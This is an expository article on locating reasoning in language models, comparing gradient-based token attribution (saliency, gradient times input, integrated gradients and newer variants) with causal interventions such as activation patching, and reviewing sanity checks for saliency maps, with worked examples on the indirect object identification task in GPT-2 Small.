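# Gradient-based token attribution and causal intervention as ways of locating reasoning in language models

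## What does it mean to ask where a model's reasoning happens?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It can write sentences by repeatedly adding to the text and predicting again, and it sometimes correctly solves problems that take several steps. Interpretability researchers study how these networks arrive at their outputs. One of their tasks is localisation, which means finding which words in the prompt and which intermediate numbers inside the network an answer depends on. Some researchers compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes. Others intervene by overwriting something in the network, letting the rest of the computation run, and recording how the output changes. Both methods produce a score for each word or internal part, so it is easy to overlook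 that the scores measure different things.

"Reasoning" here means any intermediate computation that takes a model from a prompt to an answer the prompt does not state outright, whether or not the model writes down its steps.

### From text to a prediction

Before a model can process a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use as a standard test case, the list has 768 entries. The model must also represent word order. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that older models add a position vector to the embedding, while most current ones introduce position later, inside the attention computation.

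The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 Small. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. At any depth it is simply a sum:

state after layer ℓ = embedding + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added at this position

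Each layer adds to the residual stream in two parts. The feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 Small. At a given position, a head computes a set of weights, summing to one, over that position and all earlier ones. It takes a transformed copy of the vector at each of those positions, mixes the copies in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the residual stream at the given position. A mask sets the weight on later positions to zero, so information only moves forward through the text.

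In a standard transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem based on this, checked in the proof assistant Lean, that if no chain of attention leads from one token to a later position, the gradient of the later state with respect to that token is exactly zero. The exception is hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers that also move information between positions, by carrying a running summary along the sequence. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the flow of information in a standard transformer as going up through the layers at each position and sideways between positions.

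Because information flows sideways between positions, the vector at a position soon represents more than the token there. Elhage and colleagues chose the name "residual stream" over "embedding" because they think part of the stream's space often holds information about other tokens.

To make a prediction, the model converts the last layer's vector at the last position into one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to give probabilities. A localisation method needs a single number to explain, called the metric, and the log-probability of the correct token is the obvious choice. But Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that a score for one token mixes together grammar, meaning and everything else that makes the token likely.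 Many studies therefore use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total, so the logit difference equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. Nanda observes in *Attribution Patching* that it also cancels the effect of any part of the network that raises both logits equally.

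### A small inference to work with

The standard test case is the incomplete sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", whose natural next word is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to reverse-engineer GPT-2 Small.

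The sentence doesn't state who received the bag, but Wang and colleagues describe three steps that are enough to work it out: collect the names so far (John, Mary, John), discard the one that appears twice, and output the remaining one. Over 100,000 sentences built from templates, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference between the two names was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The right name's own probability averaged only 49%, but the sentence could also continue with "the clerk" or "her".

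To test whether the model relies on repetition rather than, say, the grammar of "gave", Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions the right name again, such as "Mary had a good day". With both names now repeated, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence mentioned the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is decent behavioural evidence for the middle step, though they say they do not fully understand what happens inside the model on the altered prompts.

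Researchers still use IOI. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and the model fails often enough to study, with 79.7% accuracy in that run. IOI is a tiny task, and the model is far weaker than current ones, so a method that works there may not work elsewhere. But many people have studied IOI, so a method's results can be compared with earlier findings.

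### Four things "where" can mean

Someone who asks where GPT-2 Small works out the answer "Mary" could be asking for any of four kinds of thing. The prompt's 14 tokens determine the number of candidates.

| Kind of place | Example | Candidates in this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Input token | the second "John" | 14 |
| Internal state at a token position and layer | the residual stream at the final "to" after layer 8 | 182 (14 positions, each with its embedding and 12 later states) |
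| Component | a head that copies names forward | 144 heads, or 36,864 feed-forward neurons |
| Written reasoning step | "John is the giver, so Mary receives the bag" | none, unless the model writes something before it answers |

An input token is the easiest location to show to a person, but also the least informative. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that input attribution identifies which parts of the text matter for a prediction but does not necessarily show how the model uses them.

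Components are easy to confuse with states. A head operates at every token position, so the claim that it matters is different from the claim that it matters at the final token. Specifying the position as well as the head multiplies the 144 candidates by 14. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for IOI, meaning a small subgraph of components that they claim carries out the task. The circuit contains 26 heads, which is 18% of the heads in the model but, by their count, only 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position.

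Many models now write out a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer. At each step the model processes the prompt together with the text it has written so far (*How Does Reasoning Flow?*, 2026), so a sentence of reasoning is both an output of earlier computation and an input to later computation. The sentence also spans many token positions, each with its own stack of states. IOI, by contrast, involves only one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to logits. Most methods for finding circuits also explain the choice of one specific token within a single pass, and Barez and colleagues count behaviour that unfolds over many generated tokens among the hard open problems.

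### A token can matter in one place and do its work in another

The final "to" in the prompt doesn't indicate who got the bag, since the same word would be there if the answer were "John". Yet the model computes its prediction from the last vector at this position, and once the last layer has run, the vectors at the other 13 positions have no effect on the next token. Before the first layer, the vector at "to" encodes only that word and its place in the sentence, and all the information about John and Mary is at other positions. These facts follow from the architecture, without any experiment. Somewhere in between, attention has to move the information that determines the answer to the final position.

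Wang and colleagues traced how the model predicts "Mary". At the second "John", certain attention heads attend mostly to the first "John" and add a signal that this name has occurred before. At "to", a second group of heads reads that signal from the second "John". This steers a third group, also at "to", away from both mentions of John, so they attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. According to Nanda, the signal moves from the second "John" to the "to" position at layers 7 and 8.

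The second "John" is a very important input token, because changing it to "Mary" ought to reverse the prediction. In the last few layers, however, the state that matters is the one at "to". A method that scores input tokens and one that scores late states could therefore give completely different results for this sentence, and both could be correct.

Even the phrase "the state that carries John's information" is imprecise, because part of that information is a position rather than a name. The heads at "to" receive one signal giving the repeated name and another giving the position where it first appeared, and Wang and colleagues found that the position had the larger effect. Nanda also cautions that following a piece of information through the network is not the same as finding out what the network computes with it. The model could check for repetition at the second "John" and send the result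 to "to", or it could send only the name and make the comparison at "to". A map of where the decisive information is located would look the same in both cases.

### Slopes and counterfactuals

Researchers can test any proposed location of a model's reasoning in two basic ways. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that both apply to inputs and to internal components.

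One approach is to measure how steeply the metric changes in response to a tiny change at a given place in the model. Suppose someone raises one of the 768 numbers in the embedding of "John" by a very small amount and holds the rest of the input fixed. If the logit difference rises by three times that amount, the slope for that number is 3. The gradient is the list of all 768 slopes. It describes the model's sensitivity at the current input, and the usual saliency scores derive from it.

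A gradient also gives a forecast for larger changes, on the assumption that the slope stays the same all the way. Multiply each slope by the change in its number and add up the products. In symbols, for a metric F, a vector o somewhere in the network and a change Δ to that vector:

F(o + Δ) − F(o) ≈ gradient · Δ

This is a first-order approximation. It assumes the current rate of change will hold, like a driver using the current speedometer reading to estimate the distance covered in the next hour. That method is nearly perfect for the next second but may be useless for an hour of city traffic. For a smooth function, the error shrinks with the square of the change.

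The other way is to ask what the output would have been if the vector had been different. The experimenter sets the vector to another value õ, reruns everything downstream, and takes the difference in output, which Zhang and colleagues write as F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o). The "do" marks that the experimenter forced the value. For internal states, the main version of this is activation patching, which takes õ from a run on a second prompt.

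The result of an intervention depends on what replaces the original token. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" should make the model switch its answer to "John". Replacing it with "Anna" leaves neither candidate repeated, so the logit difference should fall towards zero without reversing. Both are fair tests of whether the second "John" matters, but they give different numbers. The gradient needs no replacement, but it measures the effect of very small changes to the embedding of "John", and these don't produce the embedding of any other word.

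Gradient attribution and causal intervention can give very different answers, as a toy case from Xu and colleagues shows. A model chooses between two tokens using only one input number, u. The first token's logit is 20u and the second's is always 0. At u = 1, the model is almost certain of the first token, and the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to u is about 0.00000004. A first-order estimate from this gradient predicts almost no change if u is set to −1, but the log-probability actually falls by about 20 and the model picks the second token.

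The error in this example comes from the metric. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so it flattens out once the model is nearly certain. The logit difference is 20u, a straight line with slope 20, so it gives a forecast of −40 for the same change, which is exactly right. In a real network, the logits are also curved functions of the input, so using the logit difference removes this source of error but leaves others. Near-certainty is also not rare. Xu and colleagues collected prompts that real programs send to language models, and Qwen3-8B gave the output token more than 99% of the probability in one in five outputs.

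Interventions can also give a misleading zero. Zhang and colleagues call causal methods the gold standard of localisation, which seems fair when an intervention shows that a place has an effect, but a null result is weaker evidence. If a prompt states the same fact twice, deleting either copy may leave the answer unchanged because the other copy is still there. A researcher who deletes one at a time would then conclude that the model uses neither. When Xu and colleagues planted duplicates on purpose, scores based on removing one passage at a time separated used from unused content with an AUROC between 54.0 and 68.8, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Zero effect in such a test shows only that the model could do without the item while everything else stayed in place, so the model may still have used it.

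## How do saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients score a token?

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, also computes the slopes used for attribution. One forward pass to the metric and one backward pass give the slope of the metric with respect to every number in every token's embedding. For the 14 tokens of the IOI sentence in GPT-2 Small, that makes 14 × 768 = 10,752 slopes. The backward pass is fast. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds. The methods below differ in how they turn these slopes into one number per token and in where they measure the slopes.

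### Saliency: the size of the gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on a classifier's score. They started from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and a larger weight, positive or negative, means a pixel matters more. For a deep network, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the class score at the image and ranked pixels by its absolute value. A colour pixel has three gradient values, one per colour channel, and they kept the largest absolute value. A small change to a highly ranked pixel can change the class score a lot.

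A token embedding has hundreds of slopes instead of three. According to Ferrando and colleagues, researchers commonly take a norm, meaning a measure of the gradient vector's length:

saliency of token i = ‖∇ᵢF‖

Here F is the metric and ∇ᵢF is its gradient with respect to the embedding xᵢ. Liu and colleagues prove that, when saliency uses the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), the largest first-order change in F from moving the embedding a tiny distance ε in any direction is ε times the saliency. Saliency is never negative, so a token that supports the answer can get the same score as one that counts against it.

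### Gradient times input: an estimate of removal

The second method takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

gradient times input for token i = ∇ᵢF · xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero. Setting the embedding xᵢ to zero changes it by −xᵢ, so the linear estimate is that the metric F falls by ∇ᵢF · xᵢ. By this estimate, a token with a positive score supports the answer and a token with a negative score works against it.

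The dot product equals the length of the gradient times the length of the embedding times the cosine of the angle between them. A token whose embedding is almost perpendicular to the gradient can therefore have a large saliency but a score near zero on gradient times input.

### How the summary changes the ranking

Suppose a model with two-dimensional embeddings reads three tokens with the invented values below. The L1 norm is the sum of absolute values. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching embedding entry and adds the products. The last column gives the L2 norm of those products instead of their sum.

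| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L2 norm of gradient | L1 norm of gradient | Signed sum of products | L2 norm of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | (2, −2) | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4 | 0 | 5.7 |
| C | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

Token A ranks first by the L2 norm of the gradient, B by the L1 norm of the gradient-times-input products, and C by the signed sum of those products. B's products are 4 and −4, which cancel in the signed sum but not in the L1 norm, so B ranks last by the signed sum.

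Papers use the name "gradient times input" for both of those columns. Ferrando and colleagues define the method as the dot product, while Liu and colleagues use the L2 norm of the products as their "Input × Gradient" baseline. A reader comparing two papers has to check which version each one uses.

The signed sum seems the better choice for most purposes because it estimates the effect of removing the whole embedding. It also stays the same when the axes of the embedding space are rotated, as does the L2 norm of the gradient, but the L1 norm and the norm of the products change. Single embedding dimensions often have no meaning of their own, so a score that depends on them is hard to interpret.

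### Where the slope is zero

A log-probability can flatten out until its gradient is almost zero, and both methods fail in any such region. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A neural network that uses ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, can compute an output f that is 0 at x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the output is saturated, meaning it has levelled off and its slope is 0. Saliency is therefore 0 and gradient times input is 0 × 2 = 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

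Shrikumar and colleagues found what looks like the same problem in a network trained to recognise DNA sequences that contain both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they show, gradient times input missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, and the difference can be large even where the slope is zero. This is limited evidence, because it is one sequence in a paper that proposes a rival method, but the researchers had designed the task and knew the right answer.

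### Integrated gradients: averaging along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues keep ordinary gradients but measure them at many points. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled in each dimension:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

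In this formula, i indexes the individual numbers in the embeddings, and α is the fraction of the path covered so far. A token's score is the sum of the attributions for the numbers in its embedding. All the embeddings move together, so at α = 0.5 every embedding in the prompt is halfway between its baseline and its real value.

In the ReLU example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the path consists of the points 2α. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an IG score of 1, which equals the true change in the output.

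In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With five points in this example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), two of the five slopes are 1 and the estimate is 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass, so IG takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as saliency.

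### Completeness and the other axioms

IG scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and the proof is short. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the metric at fraction α of the path. By the chain rule, its slope along the path is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right. This holds even if F has kinks like the one in ReLU, as long as F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Users can also use completeness to check the computation, because if the scores don't add up to the measured difference, the program used too few points.

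Only the signed sum over dimensions preserves this property. Taking a norm of each token's IG vector, as Liu and colleagues do, produces scores with no fixed total.

Sundararajan and colleagues built IG around two other requirements, which they call axioms. The first, sensitivity, is that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Gradients violate this at x = 2 in the ReLU example. IG satisfies it because each unchanged feature's score contains a factor of zero, so the changed feature gets the whole difference in output.

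The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks get the same scores if they give the same output for every input. Gradients satisfy this axiom, since the slope of a function doesn't depend on the intermediate steps used to compute it. DeepLIFT violates it because it passes ratios of finite differences back through the network, and the chain rule does not hold for those in general. Sundararajan and colleagues show two networks that compute the same function but get different DeepLIFT scores.

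*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies implementation invariance by arguing that scores could otherwise carry information about the architecture. But researchers trying to locate reasoning inside a model partly want that information. One model might detect the repeated name at the second "John" and another at the final "to". If their outputs agreed on every possible input, IG would give their tokens identical scores, so input-level IG could not distinguish the two models. Researchers who want to distinguish them take gradients at internal activations.

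Methods that satisfy the axioms can also give different scores to the input tokens themselves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that there are as many unknown scores as features but only one output to divide among them, and that a method may satisfy the axioms without giving a useful explanation. Integrating gradients along any smooth path from baseline to input yields scores that satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Methods that average over several paths can also meet this condition.

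Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley–Shubik method on the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so IG gives it the full score of 1 and gives x₂ nothing. Shapley–Shubik, which switches features on one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results somewhat subjective. In an intervention, setting either input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1, including x₂, which IG scored at zero. That zero doesn't break the sensitivity axiom, which only covers cases where a single feature differs from the baseline.

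### How the baseline changes the answer

Take a function that multiplies two inputs, F = x₁ × x₂, at the point (3, 2), where the output is 6. Gradient times input gives 6 to each input, for a total of 12, twice the actual output. IG always gets the total right, but the division depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | IG score of x₁ | IG score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
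| (2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

x₂ looks five times as important as x₁ with the second baseline, but x₁ looks three times as important as x₂ with the third. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, but all three meet that condition. The scores differ because IG scores only the change from the baseline to the input. The baseline (2, 0) already contains two thirds of x₁, so only the remaining third is scored.

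For images, black is a natural baseline and also a possible picture. Text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros. They acknowledge that no text produces it, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word. This argument is weaker for current language models because, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, these models normalise the vector at each position before every attention and feed-forward block, which removes most of the difference between short and long vectors.

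A padding token, which programs use to fill up short inputs, is at least in the vocabulary, but a model may not have learned to treat its embedding as missing information. An average of all embeddings has a typical size but corresponds to no token, and if it lies closer to some words than to others, it can shift credit away from them, as the baseline (2, 0) does. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) also list a random sample from the training data as a common baseline. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that a study should report its baseline along with its scores. This seems right, and for text it would be sensible to try at least two baselines and check whether the top tokens stay the same.

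### Embeddings that belong to no word

Even with a good baseline, the path from the baseline to the input passes through embeddings that don't belong to any token, such as the embedding of "John" multiplied by one half. The model was never trained on such inputs, but IG averages its gradients on them together with its gradient on the real input.

Liu and colleagues examined gradients along the path from baseline to input in a small Llama model, using a sentence that leads the model to predict that the sentence's subject is "liberal". The saliency of that word's logit was highest at "Columbia", the informative token. IG with a zero baseline put far too much weight on the first tokens of the sentence. Near the baseline, at α around 0.01, the gradients were concentrated on early positions and were so large that they dominated the average. Liu and colleagues attribute these large early gradients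 to attention sinks, language models' tendency to attend heavily to the first tokens whatever those tokens are. At intermediate values of α, the highest gradients were often on function words such as "and".

This is a convincing diagnosis of one example, but the way Liu and colleagues summarize the attributions may make the problem look worse. They take the L2 norm over dimensions, so large positive and negative entries at an early token do not cancel, whereas they could in the signed sum that completeness requires. IG also beat their own methods in one of their twelve benchmark comparisons. Ferrando and colleagues mention later variants of IG adapted to discrete text.

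### Two methods from 2026

Earlier gradient methods explain a single number, usually the logit of one token. This is awkward when many next words would do equally well. Jacobian Scopes, the family of methods that Liu and colleagues propose, generalises saliency to other features of the prediction. Let y be the model's final vector at the last position, after normalisation, and let Jₜ be the matrix of slopes of y with respect to the embedding of token t. The user picks a direction v in the space of y, and the score is

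influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

A single backward pass from the number v · y, with v held fixed, gives this score for all tokens. Liu and colleagues offer three choices of v:

- Semantic Scope uses the vector that the model multiplies with y to get the target token's logit. The result is exactly the L2 saliency of that logit. For IOI, the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John" would give the saliency of the logit difference.
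- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement of y changes the whole probability distribution most. Liu and colleagues made it for tasks such as translation. When their model translated a difficult phrase from Dante's *Inferno*, its top candidates each began a different phrasing, so the logit of any one candidate would have told only part of the story.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. Lengthening y scales up all the logits together and makes the model more confident. Liu and colleagues made this version for forecasting number sequences, where the probability spreads over a range of neighbouring values and the width of that range is of interest.

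Fisher Scope scores tokens by the curvature of the KL divergence, the standard measure of change between two distributions. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so its slope at the starting point is zero for every token and a first-order score would be useless. Liu and colleagues can compute the curvature from the output probabilities without another pass through the network. They keep only the most sensitive direction, which on average accounts for about 37% of the total sensitivity in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. All three scores are still local and unsigned, and like ordinary saliency, they go to zero where the network is flat.

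Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, address the flat regions directly. They designed HETA for models that generate text from left to right, and it combines three quantities for each token i and a target token T:

score = Mᵢ × (β × Sᵢ + γ × Iᵢ)

The gate Mᵢ follows attention through the layers along paths that end at the target's position, weights those paths by the size of the vectors that attention moves, and scales the results to sum to one over all tokens. Sᵢ measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. The full table of second derivatives, the Hessian, would be far too large to build, so the program estimates Sᵢ from the Hessian's products with random vectors. Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without a mask on the token. Pramanik and colleagues set β and γ to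 0.5.

The curvature term gives limited help with saturation. In the ReLU example, the second derivative at x = 2 is zero, like the first. Pramanik and colleagues also motivate HETA with the smooth function log(1 + exp(z)), which is nearly flat for very negative z. At z = −10, its slope is about 0.000045, and its second derivative is the same to two digits. Curvature can detect an influence where the slope is zero but the function bends, as at the top of a hill, and Pramanik and colleagues report that removing the term lowers HETA's benchmark results. On a long flat stretch, only the masking term can detect the effect. Computing that term means masking a token and running the model again, which is an intervention and adds a forward pass for each token. On a six-billion-parameter model, the full method took 455 seconds for 1,000 examples of 512 tokens, or 330 seconds with a faster approximation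 of the Hessian.

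## Do saliency maps depend on what the model has learned?

Gradient methods return a score for every token even when the network's weights are random. If a random network's scores closely resemble a trained network's, the trained network's scores reveal little about what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The tests used image classifiers, where a saliency map is a picture with one score per pixel.

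"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares saliency maps for Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp transitions in an image without any model or training data. Some of the maps look strikingly similar to the edge detector's output, which raises the suspicion that they depend little on what the network has learned. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird light up may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its outline, but the outline is in the photograph regardless of what the network does.

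### Random weights and random labels

The weight randomisation test compares a trained network's saliency map of an image with the map the same architecture produces with random weights. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues re-initialised the layers one by one from the output layer down, recomputing the map after each, until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. They also re-initialised single layers, leaving all the others as trained.

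The label randomisation test uses a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it reproduces more than 95% of those labels. The network can only do this by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If a map reflects what a network has learned about the relation between images and labels, this network's maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

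Besides Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues used a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They measured similarity in four ways:

- Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels' scores, with the signs kept
- the same correlation after taking absolute values
- SSIM, an index that compares the local means, variances and covariances of two images
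- the correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarise the edges in each map

All four were below 0.005 in size when they compared real gradient maps with Gaussian noise, so a high value does indicate shared structure.

| Method | Maps after weight randomisation | Maps after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | change | change substantially |
| GradCAM | change | change and become more disconnected |
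| Gradient times input, IG | keep the visible shape of the object but lose the order of signed scores | change sign in many places but keep the shape of the input |
| Guided backpropagation | stay almost the same | change somewhat but still mark most of the digit as positive |

GradCAM computes a coarse map from gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation is ordinary backpropagation except that it sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. Guided backpropagation failed the test, and so did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. In one example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps from a network trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays and from one with completely random weights. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that guided backpropagation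 partly reconstructs the input image.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing. Gradient times input and IG are harder to classify. After several blocks of Inception v3 were given random weights, the bird was still recognisable in their maps, and the unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity remained high. But the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

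### How the input shows through

In a linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient is the weight vector w, so with random weights the gradient map is white noise. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel by its weight, so random weights produce a noisy version of the original picture. Integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline gives the same map as gradient times input.

If we multiply an image that is one-fifth white pixels (1) and four-fifths black pixels (0) by two unrelated sets of random weights with mean zero, the black pixels score zero both times and the white pixels always have larger absolute scores. The expected rank correlation between the two maps is therefore about 0.98 when signs are ignored. When signs are kept, it is zero, because a white pixel that ranks above the black pixels in one map is equally likely to rank above or below them in the other. Adebayo and colleagues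 found the effect particularly strong on MNIST, where the background is zero.

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of IG's three inventors, replied in 2018 that IG passes the cascading randomisation test when the scores keep their signs. This is true for rank correlation, and Adebayo and colleagues' own signed results agree, but the SSIM and HOG similarity they computed on signed ImageNet maps stayed high. Many users also rank features by absolute score to find which ones the model relies on, and in the example above that ranking mostly reproduces the input.

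Plain gradients can also highlight edges in an image because of the convolutional architecture alone, without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there. At an edge the pattern changes, so the gradient changes too and the edge appears in the map.

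### Does the choice of task decide the result?

Sometimes a map ought to stay the same. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a random network may respond to it and to little else, much like a trained one. A perfectly faithful method would then highlight the digit in both cases. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this confounds the original experiments. The task determines both what the trained network learns and what the test images look like, so a single natural task cannot isolate the network's influence on the map. They propose averaging over all the tasks that the image could belong to:

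effect of training = Σₜ P(task t | image) × (map after training on t − map from a random network)

They then designed tasks where they knew which part of the image should matter. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged images. In another, they added rectangles or circles to digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In a third, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy.

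Guided backpropagation passed the test on the pairs. Its map for the fine-tuned network highlighted only the espresso, while its maps for a random network and the pretrained network before fine-tuning highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients behaved the same way, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but they knew the right answers. Their results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the model. The results are less useful to someone with an ordinary image, such as a bone X-ray whose map looks the same whether or not the model has been trained. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on it. They worry that, with well-chosen tasks, Adebayo and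 colleagues' test may be too weak to distinguish between the available methods.

### What survives when the top layers are random

Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the procedure. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the random upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must score that pixel near zero before and after randomisation. When they randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, another image classifier, areas such as grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant.

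Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of activations is at least five times as large as another group of the same size, and random weights with mean zero connect both to a neuron in the next layer. Binder and colleagues proved that the chance that the large group contributes positively and the small group contributes at least as much is at most about 6%. Regions with strong activations in the last trained layer are therefore likely to dominate the map even if every layer above it is random. Taking absolute values makes the problem worse because it hides the changes of sign that randomisation causes.

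Their third example is more relevant to language models. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer, much of the signal bypassed the random weights, so the network's logits still correlated strongly with the original ones. The saliency map barely changed, which is appropriate given that correlation.

A transformer's residual stream works in the same way. If one layer of GPT-2 Small is randomised, the embedding and the earlier layers' contributions are still in the sum. Even in a completely random GPT-2, the last token's embedding reaches the output directly, while information from other tokens can get there only through attention. In the IOI prompt, a faithful method should therefore give the final "to" a fairly high score whether or not the model is trained. A test that penalises similar scores for trained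 and random models would count this correct result against the method.

Binder and colleagues also show that a useless map can do very well on the test. The part of SSIM that compares structure depends on the covariance between two maps. Noise independent of the image has an expected covariance of zero with any other map, so a method that outputs such noise gets close to the best possible result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which partly explains why plain gradients do so well.

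Binder and colleagues tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, blurring the regions that each method scored highest and measuring how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and IG, although it had ranked below them under randomisation. They acknowledge that blurred images are unnatural, so this ranking is not definitive either. They recommend using randomisation only to decide whether a map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

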